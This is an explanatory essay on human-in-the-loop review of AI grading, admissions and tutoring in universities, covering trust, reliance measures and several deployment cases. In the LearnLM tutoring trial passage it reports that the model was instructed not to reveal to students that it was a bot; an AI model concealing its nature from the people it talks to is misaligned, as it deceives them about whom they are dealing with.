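# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI in higher education and other high-stakes settings: its effects on trust and on decisions

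## What human-in-the-loop oversight is and why it is expected to build trust

Human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to review or approve the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect. Universities, hospitals, courts, employers and public agencies often offer it when someone objects to a machine making decisions about people. Offering it implies that someone will notice the machine's mistakes. These institutions usually also hope it will build trust, so that students or patients accept the result more readily because a person vouched for it.

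In a hypothetical exam, an AI system grades 1,000 scripts and gets 80 wrong, meaning that the mark differs from the one a careful panel of examiners would settle on after reading the whole script. Some of the 80 marks are too high and some are too low. A lecturer must sign off the marks before any student sees them, and she can change any of them. She doesn't know which marks are wrong, and she probably doesn't know how many are.

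The set-up is fairly realistic. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), a study of grading with large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots), the model proposes scores and feedback while the instructor remains responsible for the final grades. The study also recommends that a grading assistant flag uncertain or inconsistent cases for human review. The lecturer in the example, however, gets only 1,000 marks and a button, with no cases flagged.

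### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the term causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They compare the person to a gate. By this definition, a lecturer whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop, even if signing off has become routine.

In human-on-the-loop oversight, the AI acts by default and a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare this to a switch. In the exam example, the university would release all the marks at noon on Friday unless the lecturer stopped them. She may do the same reading as before, but if she falls ill on Thursday the marks go out anyway, whereas under the original arrangement the students would have had to wait.

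A decision is fully automated when nobody has to approve it and nobody is watching with the power to stop it, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls "human-out-of-the-loop". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention that has legal or other significant effects on someone. The test in UK data protection law, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, is whether there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, which suggests that a signature alone may not be enough.

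The ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 made human oversight one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and named in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches as ways of achieving it. The group distinguished the two differently from Baum and Laux. In its definitions, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group thought was often "neither possible nor desirable". On-the-loop means that a human can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. A lecturer who could stop any mark but need not approve any would arguably be in the loop under these definitions. Baum and Laux's distinction is more useful for exams because it shows whether a mark could have gone out without anyone approving it, which a student might reasonably ask.

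Baum and Laux also reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared for the job and able to do it. By their definition, a lecturer who repeatedly clicks "approve" without judging anything is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the broader, ordinary sense of supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. The lecturer's sign-off fits that definition. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but having the power to approve or block an output is different from checking it, and a university can arrange for one without getting the other.

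In machine learning, "human in the loop" often has a different meaning. It refers to a person who labels training examples, such as those the system is most uncertain about. Suppose the company behind the grading system paid teachers to mark 20,000 old scripts so that the system could learn from them. Those teachers would have influenced how it grades, but they would not see this year's scripts or approve any student's result. So a company could say that its product "has humans in the loop" when people were involved only in its training. The two roles can also overlap. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers can use reviewers' interactions for further training, so a lecturer's correction to one student's mark might also become a training example.

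### From supervisory control to AI decisions

The idea is decades older than AI grading. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, in which an operator directs a partly autonomous machine. In 1983, nine experts met for two days in Florida to discuss such arrangements under the name "supervisory control", and Sheridan and Hennessy edited the resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984). The name comes from an analogy with an office supervisor, who gives general directions to staff, who then work out the details and report back in summary form. A person supervising a machine goes through a similar cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. The simplest example in the report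 is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic doors.

Most of this would now be called on-the-loop work, since the operator watches while the plant or aircraft runs. But the workshop also gave people the job that AI policies now give to reviewers, serving as the backup when automation fails or meets something unanticipated. The backup has to perform at the moment of greatest uncertainty, which is also when the participants saw the greatest potential for error.

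Mitchell and colleagues trace the modern term "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person has to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning. Baum and Laux note that in the weapons debate, the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful.

Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators' trust in a system to become more appropriate with time, provided that the system gave them reasonable feedback. An operator who misdirects an undersea vehicle's mechanical arm will usually see it miss. Marking exams provides very little feedback, because a lecturer who approves a wrong mark sees no sign of the error unless the student complains.

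*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study covering energy, defence and other fields, found near-universal agreement that in-the-loop review is the current default. Interviewees also widely expected a move to on-the-loop oversight as confidence grew, and one from the energy industry hoped to "incrementally release the human". On that view, in-the-loop review is partly a way to build enough confidence to reduce it.

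### The parties, and where universities use AI

An arrangement like the exam involves four parties. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the AI system. The deployer, here the university, uses the system in its own decisions. The reviewer, here the lecturer, checks the output and can change or reject it, which is called an override. The person affected is the student who receives the mark. The distinction matters because the university announces the review, the lecturer carries it out, and the student has to judge it.

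In practice, it can be hard to tell who is overseeing an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues observe that chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) blur the line between user and overseer. For example, a lecturer who asks a chatbot to draft feedback is often also the only person who reviews it. Responsibility can also be divided within a university. *AI has moved into universities' engine room* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece about the UK, describes IT departments managing some systems and registries others, while vendors add "smart" functions through routine upgrades, so that it is unclear who answers for a false plagiarism match.

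The main uses in universities are these:

- grading exams and coursework
- drafting feedback on student work
- filtering and scoring applications for admission
- at-risk alerts, which classify students by risk and may prompt a tutor to step in
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during exams
- misconduct detection, by matching text against other sources or by looking for signs of AI writing

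The amount of review these systems get varies, and outsiders often cannot tell how much there is. The Independent's *The biggest risk of AI in higher education isn't cheating* (2026) describes the software in admissions review and academic advising as "nonautonomous" because a person is in the loop and uses it as a tool. Smith is less sure that staff or students know which parts of the process involve AI. The European Commission's *Recital 56* page, which gives the reasoning behind part of the EU's AI Act, lists admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes and the monitoring of tests among the uses that should count as high-risk. The Commission explains elsewhere that such systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living.

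### The argument in four premises

Why should the lecturer's signature make students trust their marks? People who recommend human review seldom spell this out. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a research review, comes fairly close for education. It expects teachers in the review loop to correct misclassifications and interpret student work in context, and it cites emerging research suggesting that trust can grow when teachers keep authority over final judgments. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

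1. Reviewers can recognise and correct wrong or unfair outputs.
2. Reviewed decisions are therefore better.
3. People affected trust a decision more when they know that a person reviewed it.
4. That trust follows the real improvement.

The argument can fail in different ways. A university might improve the quality of its marks without increasing students' trust in them. It might also increase trust without improving the marks, which is worse because students would then have less reason to check marks that still need checking.

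Premise 1 depends on how many of the 80 wrong marks the lecturer corrects. She has no list of correct marks to check against, so she has to read a script, form her own judgement and then disagree with a number already on her screen. Correcting 70 of the 80 would be good evidence for the premise, while correcting only eight, when the errors were visible in the scripts, would be strong evidence against it. So would catching a blank script with full marks but missing an essay that deserved 62 and got 48. Unfairness may be harder to spot than plain error, because if a system marks down every answer written in an unusual but valid style, each mistake looks ordinary on its own.

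The "therefore" in premise 2 depends on an unstated assumption that the lecturer wrongly changes few of the 920 correct marks. Suppose she corrects 60 of the 80 wrong marks but also changes 70 correct marks to wrong ones. Although she caught most of the AI's errors, the students receive 90 wrong marks (20 she missed and 70 she introduced), compared with 80 from the AI alone.

Whether decisions are "better" also depends on what they are compared with. If the lecturer and the AI together do better than the AI alone, review is worth having once the university has bought the system. That doesn't show the university should have bought it, because the lecturer might have made only 50 errors unaided. Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* takes the optimistic view that some combination of people and machines is better than either alone. Evidence against this view would be pairs regularly doing worse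 than the better partner alone. Fewer errors in total might still not mean better decisions if the remaining errors mostly affected one group of students.

Evidence for premise 3 has to come from the people affected. An experiment could give two groups of students identical marks, tell one group that an AI graded the exam and the other that a lecturer reviewed the AI's marks, and then measure trust, meaning roughly their willingness to depend on the marks when something is at stake. If the groups didn't differ, that would be evidence against the premise. Lower trust in the second group would be stronger evidence against it, and could occur because some students may think the machine impartial and the lecturer not. The premise also requires students to know about the review, so a lecturer who checks the marks without telling them may improve the marks but cannot raise trust this way. But a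 university that announces the review also reveals that an AI did the marking, which may not reassure a student who had assumed otherwise.

Premise 4 is open to doubt even before we look at the evidence, because students cannot see the review. A lecturer checking 1,000 scripts needs about 167 hours at ten minutes each, but less than three hours at ten seconds each, and either way can tell students that a lecturer looked at every mark. Sheridan and Hennessy made a related point in their report, that machine operators' behaviour depends on how trustworthy they perceive a system to be, whatever its actual trustworthiness. Operators at least have instruments to look at, while students mostly have the university's word. Critics such as Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" is itself misleading because it implies safety.

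If trust rose as much after the ten-second review as after the ten-minute one, premise 4 would be false, even though the careful lecturer's students would happen to be right to trust their marks. To support the premise, trust would have to be higher where lecturers correct most of the 80 errors than where they correct few. For that to happen, students would need some way of telling which kind of lecturer they had.

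## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This definition fits students who have to decide how far to depend on their marks but cannot see how carefully a lecturer checked them. Something has to be at stake, so a student who would lose nothing from a wrong mark has no need to trust it.

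Mayer and colleagues separate trust from cooperation, because people also go along with a decision when they have no alternative. So a university can't infer from a low number of appeals that its students trust their marks, since they may think that appealing is hopeless. Trust also requires more than predictability. If an AI system always underrates unconventional essays, a student who writes them can predict her mark quite well and still be unwilling to depend on the system.

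A student's trust is distinct from the trustworthiness of the person or system she depends on. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a task, so a brilliant mathematician may be poor at spotting an AI's grading mistakes. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words.

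In this model, a student's trust depends on how she perceives these qualities and on her general propensity to trust. Her perceptions can be wrong, so she may trust a careless lecturer. Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence. First-year students who have never met their examiner are in roughly that position, and their evidence is mainly the university's statements.

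Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust in machines as well as people. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the agent, and the intention leads to action unless circumstances interfere, which they can in many ways. For example, a lecturer with 1,000 scripts due on Monday may approve marks from a system she distrusts, while another who trusts the system may mark by hand because setting it up takes too long. The two definitions differ over whether trust is an attitude or a willingness, but both distinguish it from reliance, the observable act of following an output.

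Students can rely on AI without trusting it much. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at 2 a.m. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that heavy use of a system is weak evidence of trust in it.

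### Calibrated trust

Lee and See describe trust in machines in terms of performance, process and purpose rather than qualities such as benevolence, which is hard to apply to grading software. A lecturer might trust a grading system because its marks matched hers on 50 scripts (performance), because she understands how it applies the marking scheme (process), or because the developer built it for exams like this one (purpose). Trust based on only one of these can be volatile.

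Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse automation, and too little leads them to reject help they could have used. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation failed without the crew intervening. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

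A lecturer's trust in an AI grader can be right on average and still not help her decide what to check. Suppose the AI grades nearly every short calculation correctly but misgrades one proof in four. If she knows only the overall error rate, she will check both kinds of answer equally when she should focus on the proofs. Lee and See say that trust like hers lacks "specificity", because it doesn't distinguish between the system's functions. They use "resolution" for how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A lecturer whose trust barely changes after an update doubles the error rate has poor resolution, even if her trust was well calibrated before.

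### Trust in the AI, in the decision and in the institution

The claim that human review "increases trust" is unclear unless we specify who trusts what. The lecturer may trust the AI, the student may trust the mark, and the public may trust the university. Lee and See cite research showing that even within a workplace, employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on how just and supportive it seems.

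Trust among lecturers, students and the public can change in different ways in a single term, even if the marks stay the same. For example, a lecturer might compare 100 of the AI's marks with her own, find no errors and trust the system more. If the university then tells students that an AI proposes their marks, those who had assumed that a person did the marking could trust the marks less. Local newspapers might praise the university for its openness, and the public may then trust it a little more.

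Some experimental evidence supports such splits. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages, disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible but preserved the institution's credibility.

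A lecturer's trust in an AI grading system can undermine students' reasons for trusting its marks. Students may trust reviewed marks because they assume a sceptical lecturer checks the AI's work. If she comes to trust the AI and checks less, they lose that reason. A survey showing that staff trust a grading system more is therefore not obviously good news for students.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

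Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a 12-item questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable" from 1 to 7. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a 12-item scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was. The review also warns that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement. Because these items concern "the system", they suit lecturers better than students, who would need questions about the mark or the university.

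Answers to trust questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI's recommendations. Of the dimensions of trust measured in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance.

Other studies measure trust through people's choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied which AI advisers people select when the advisers' decisions and reasoning match their own to different degrees. Such a choice shows a preference but not necessarily trust, since someone can prefer the better of two bad advisers or the one who agrees with them. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) put money at stake. Participants could send an AI up to 100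 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. Sending points comes close to the willingness to be vulnerable in Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust.

To measure reliance, researchers often count. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

- The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

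Another measure of reliance, for numerical answers, is the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer. A lecturer who first gives a mark of 50, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 58 has moved 80% of the way.

A high rate of agreement with the AI does not by itself show that a lecturer relied on it appropriately. In the exam with 1,000 scripts and 80 wrong marks, a perfect lecturer would agree with the AI on 920 scripts, or 92%. A lecturer who changed 80 marks at random would also agree on 92%, but on average only about six of the marks she changed would have been wrong. Agreement of 100% could mean that the AI made no mistakes or that the lecturer read none of the scripts. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) concluded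 that neither agreement nor switching shows whether reliance was appropriate.

### The appropriate-reliance ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a better measure. The reviewer records her own answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which her first answer already matches the AI's, because nobody can tell from those whether she followed the AI or herself. They then calculate two ratios:

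- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the reviewer was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the reviewer was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a lecturer and an AI disagree about whether 100 borderline scripts should pass. In 60 cases she is first wrong and the AI is right, and she switches in 48, so her relative AI reliance is 48/60 = 0.80. In the other 40 she is first right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 20, so her relative self-reliance is 20/40 = 0.50. Altogether she switched in 68 of 100 cases, a figure that gives no sign that she abandoned half of her correct answers when the AI contradicted them. A colleague with the same switch fraction could do far better:

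| | Lecturer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (60 cases) | 48 | 60 |
| Keeps her answer when the AI is wrong (40 cases) | 20 | 32 |
| Total switches | 68 | 68 |
| Correct final answers | 68 | 92 |

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The lecturer meets that standard on these scripts, since she got more results right than she would have by always following the AI (60) or by ignoring it (40). But 20 students got the wrong result even though she had the right one before she looked at the AI's.

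Real reviewers can have the opposite weakness and reject correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was designed to be wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's correct advice in only about 30% of the relevant cases, but resisted its wrong advice in about 72%. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice.

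Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. A reviewer can only estimate who is more likely to be right, so a sensible choice will sometimes be wrong. If nothing in the scripts helped the lecturer tell the 60 cases from the 40, her best policy would be to follow the AI every time, which would make her relative self-reliance zero.

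Guo and colleagues instead compare the reviewer with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. If the scripts contain enough information to settle every case, the ideal reasoner would switch 60 times and get all 100 right. If she had to switch 68 times, she could get at most 92 right, as the colleague did. The lecturer therefore loses eight correct answers by switching too often and another 24 by switching in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the smaller problem, switching too often.

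A university would struggle to calculate any of this from ordinary records, because the lecturer who signs off 1,000 marks sees the AI's mark first and never records an independent mark to compare with it. The university could ask her to mark a sample of scripts before seeing the AI's marks. Even then, relative self-reliance would not be her hit rate (the share of all the AI's wrong marks that she corrects), because it leaves out scripts where her own first mark was also wrong.

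### Two universities with the same error rate

Two hypothetical universities use the same grading system, which gets 80 of every 1,000 marks wrong. University A releases the marks without review and tells its students so. University B advertises that a lecturer reviews every mark, but the lecturer opens each script and approves the mark unchanged.

Students have equally good reason to depend on marks from either university. If B's students trust their marks more, at least one group's trust is badly calibrated. A's students might be too suspicious of marks that are right 92% of the time. But the extra trust at B has no basis in accuracy, because the review corrected nothing.

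The universities themselves differ in integrity, because B's words don't match its actions. I think B's advertisement is misleading even if it is literally true, because students will reasonably take "review" to mean that someone would correct an error she could see. The kind of failure depends on what B knows, though. If B sincerely believes the review works, it has shown that it is bad at running one. If B has a log showing no changes in 1,000 marks and knows the system's error rate, it has failed in integrity.

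Now suppose the system does worse on next year's exam, and the errors double to 160 at each university. If both publish that figure, A's students have a clear reason to trust their marks less. B's students may ignore it because they think the lecturer catches the mistakes. Their trust would then have poor resolution, partly because of the advertisement.

B also risks its reputation. In *The disclosure dilemma*, people judged a message's source much less trustworthy when they learned only afterwards that AI had produced the message. Discovering an empty review is different, but students who learned that B's review was empty would have at least as much reason to feel misled.

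## Where the human reviewer stands in the decision process

Even if University B's lecturer had read every script carefully, the errors she could catch would have depended on how the university set up the review. She might have seen the AI's mark before reading the script or only after deciding on her own, and she might have seen all 1,000 scripts or only 200, but students would have heard each of these arrangements called a "review."

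Applied to the exam, the main designs look like this:

| Design | What the lecturer sees, in order | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | The AI's mark and the script together | No mark goes out |
| Independent scores | The script alone, with another person reading it if her score and the AI's are far apart | No mark goes out |
| AI summary, human decision | The AI's summary, then as much of the script as she chooses | No mark goes out |
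| AI draft, human edit | The AI's draft feedback alongside the script | Usually, no feedback goes out |
| Confidence-based routing | Only the scripts on which the AI is least certain | The AI's other marks go out |
| Random sample | A set of scripts that she picks by lot | The AI's other marks go out |

### Approval of every output

*Auto-assessment of assessment* (Khan, Topham and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI suggest grades for coursework and qualified instructors then review them. The paper also reports a survey of 117 academics in the UK, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq, about 72% of whom saw benefits in using AI for "autonomous assessment".

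Higher Ed Dive reports that the University of Pennsylvania uses AI for admissions tasks it calls "administrative rather than evaluative", such as confirming that an application is complete and interpreting grading scales consistently. Staff review the results before they affect an applicant's file.

This design is attractive because no mark counts until a lecturer approves it. But approving the AI's mark takes one click, while changing it means reading the script, choosing another mark and perhaps writing down a reason. So for a lecturer who is short of time, the AI's mark is the default in practice.

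A lecturer checking an AI's marks is most likely to miss plausible errors, partly because seeing a low mark first may lead her to read a good essay as a weak one. Her approval also can't fix a problem with the material itself. If the scanner skipped a page, she and the AI would both be judging an incomplete script, and she might not realise it.

### Independent scores and a rule for disagreement

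Universities had two people score the same work long before AI. Two trained readers still evaluate each applicant at the University of California, Los Angeles, which gets more than 145,000 first-year applications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews*.

At Virginia Tech, two people used to score each of an applicant's four short essays on a 12-point scale, and a third person read the essay if their scores differed by more than four points. In 2025 the university replaced one of the two readers with an AI model. A second person now reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, 2025). Admissions staff still make all the final decisions. Other universities may copy the design. Several had contacted Virginia Tech about it, although they were wary of a backlash (Fortune, 2025).

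Virginia Tech describes the AI's job as confirming the human reader's score. If that means the human score stands whenever the two are close, then the AI is checking the person, rather than the usual reverse. In the lecturer's exam, a wrong AI mark reaches the student unless the lecturer intervenes. At Virginia Tech, a wrong AI score would either prompt an unnecessary extra reading or leave an essay without one it needed.

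Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) leave open who scores first and whether the human reader can see the AI's score. A Forbes interview with Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, reposted in COWC's *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, refers to the "AI second review". That suggests the person scores first, which would also fit the idea of confirming a score. But the scoring order matters less than whether the reader sees the AI's score before giving her own. If she would have given an essay 5 and the AI gives it 8, the three-point gap would mean a second person reads the essay. If she sees the 8 and settles on 6, the gap is only two and nobody else reads it.

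Even when the scores are independent, the rule can only catch errors that the reader and the AI don't share. For example, a reader might give a 5 to an essay that deserves a 9. If the AI gives it a 9, a second person will review the essay. But if the AI gives it a 6, the two scores seem to confirm each other and the applicant gets a low score.

The AI and human readers could make the same errors because the model's training material included past applicants' essays. If it also included the scores, and earlier readers had undervalued a certain kind of answer, the AI may have learned to undervalue it too. Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, which could have reduced this risk. Espinoza told the Los Angeles Times that the AI is consistent and doesn't get tired. That should help avoid the random errors tired readers make, but a consistent scorer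 also repeats the same mistake on every similar essay.

It's also hard to say whether the two-point rule is stricter in practice than the old four-point one. If a model learned to predict typical human scores, its score might be close to the reader's more often than a second person's would be. In that case, the lower threshold might not lead to many more extra readings.

The university's main reason for the change was volume. It received 57,622 applications for fall 2025, or about 230,000 essays. At two minutes per reading, removing one human reader per essay saves about 7,700 hours, slightly less than the "at least 8,000" that Espinoza quoted. Extra readings after disagreements would reduce the saving. They would take about 770 hours if a tenth of the essays needed one, although the old system also required some.

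### AI summary followed by a human decision

At Syracuse University, AI will "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts, Higher Ed Dive reports. The AI puts grades on a uniform scale, gathers information on the applicant's high school and drafts a short summary to attach to the application. Admissions readers can also ask it questions about an applicant's materials. Staff review all the applications and make every decision.

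Under this design, the AI can't reject anyone, but it can affect what the reader believes about an applicant before she opens the file. Suppose a French applicant has an average of 15 out of 20, a strong result in France. If the AI converts it to 75%, the applicant looks mediocre. The summary looks normal, so to find the mistake the reader would have to open the original transcript and know how French schools mark.

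Omissions are even harder to notice than false statements. If the summary leaves out that the applicant's school offered no advanced courses, the reviewer has no false sentence to check. She could ask the AI about the school, but only if she thought its course offerings might matter.

Syracuse tested its process on past applications with the personal information removed, though Higher Ed Dive gives no results. Penn has a useful extra step. Its staff review the AI's interpretation of grading scales before it affects the file, so a colleague has already reviewed any converted grade that a reader relies on.

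A score can play the same role as a summary. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had automatically rated the grammar and writing quality of application essays since 2019, according to contract documents described in The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The university called the results "data points" and said that trained people evaluated every application comprehensively. CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026) reports that the university has since reversed the decision to score essays this way. A spokesperson said it did so because applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful.

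An evaluator reading one application at a time would struggle to spot that problem. A high rating on a polished essay looks correct, and in a narrow sense it is. But the rating had become less informative because so many essays were now polished, and only someone who compared many applications over several years could see this.

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) uses AI to collect evidence that human reviewers then examine directly. Applicants who had submitted research projects appeared on video while an AI-powered voice questioned them about their work, much as in a dissertation defence. Faculty and admissions officers reviewed the recordings along with the rest of the application. The tool helped screen roughly 10% of recent early applicants.

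Because the reviewers have the recording, they can tell if the AI misunderstood an answer or asked a confusing question, but not how the applicant would have answered a better one. A human interviewer who heard something odd about an experiment might have asked about it for five minutes, but if the AI moved on, the reviewers have no such exchange to review.

### AI draft edited by a person

When the AI's output is text, the reviewer can do more than accept or reject it. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 19 school teachers in Washington state. An AI drafted feedback and scores on students' work, and the teachers reviewed the drafts and returned their own feedback and grades.

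Teachers could also let students see the AI's feedback first and resubmit their work, in which case any mistakes reached students before the teacher had reviewed the feedback. Some mistakes were obvious, such as when the AI scored some students out of 10 and others out of 20 on one teacher's 10-point assessment. Among the 13 teachers who returned surveys, 18% rated the feedback incorrect or misleading.

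Showing students the draft has an advantage because they know what they meant to write. Some students in the pilot asked their teacher whether a low score was accurate when the comments were so positive. But students have little reason to report an error in their favour, so this helps with only some mistakes.

The most detailed evidence on this design comes from a randomised trial of tutoring with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). Both organisations were testing their own products, as LearnLM is a language model that Google adapted for teaching and Eedi is an online mathematics platform.

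Students received help when they got the first question of a study unit wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor. For students in the tutor group, the platform also randomly assigned each session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. In the supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and were instructed to revise each message until they would be happy to send it as their own.

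Students saw the same screen in both kinds of session. When they agreed to take part, they learned that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot.

After adjusting for students' earlier performance, the researchers estimated these success rates:

| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
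| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as tutors alone on the first two measures, and both did much better than hints. The 5.5-point advantage on the next unit is less certain. Its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative, although the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability of an advantage.

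Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%). LearnLM tended to keep asking students to explain answers they had already got right, and tutors let the students move on before they lost patience. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

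Like any agreement rate, the approval rate alone doesn't show how good the drafts were. The size of an edit also doesn't show how much it mattered. Changes of one or two characters nearly always involved an emoji, but in one minimal edit the tutor corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3.

After the trial, tutors looked for factual errors and found five, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all drafts. But they describe this systematic review as covering the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Any error a tutor missed during a session would be among the 2,691 drafts approved unchanged, so we can infer little from the 0.1% figure about how many errors reached students.

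The trial's biggest limitation as evidence about oversight is that no students used LearnLM without a tutor, so it can't isolate what supervision added. Unsupervised LearnLM might have done just as well, given how many drafts the tutors left alone. It might also have done much worse, because a student who gives up halfway through a chat learns nothing from the rest of it. The researchers had good reason to supervise every session, since the students were children and the risks were uncertain. The results support using LearnLM with a tutor, but a school can't tell from them whether it could do without the tutor.

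In an informal simulation with six tutors, supervised sessions took longer than sessions in which tutors wrote everything themselves (5.1 minutes compared with 3.9), but tutors could handle more of them at once (3.5 compared with 2.3). The researchers estimated from this that a supervising tutor could complete 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, cutting the cost per session by about 14%. However, a tutor following three or four conversations has less attention for each draft, and the simulation didn't measure whether more errors got through.

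### Confidence-based routing

Reviewing every case takes time, so some systems send people only the cases the AI is least certain about. In *Pensieve Grader*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe their company's platform for grading handwritten answers in science and mathematics courses. It has graded more than 300,000 student responses at over 20 institutions.

Pensieve Grader labels each of its grades as high, medium or low confidence, and the instructor decides how much to review. She might accept every grade for homework, but accept only the high-confidence grades for an exam and check the others herself. She can also hide the AI's grade while marking, so that her score is independent of it, or require manual confirmation, so that she approves every grade. So students who know only that their university uses this software don't know what kind of review their answers got.

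Before the main grading starts, instructors also correct a few examples that the AI has graded. The system turns these corrections into more detailed grading instructions, which the instructors can edit. One correction can improve hundreds of grades, but if an instructor misreads an example, her mistake could affect just as many.

Under routing, the reviewer doesn't see the errors the AI makes with high confidence. Yang and colleagues report that 95.4% of high-confidence grades were accurate, ranging from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry. If 800 of the lecturer's 1,000 marks were high-confidence and 4.6% of those were wrong, about 37 wrong marks would go out unreviewed, however carefully she read the other 200 scripts.

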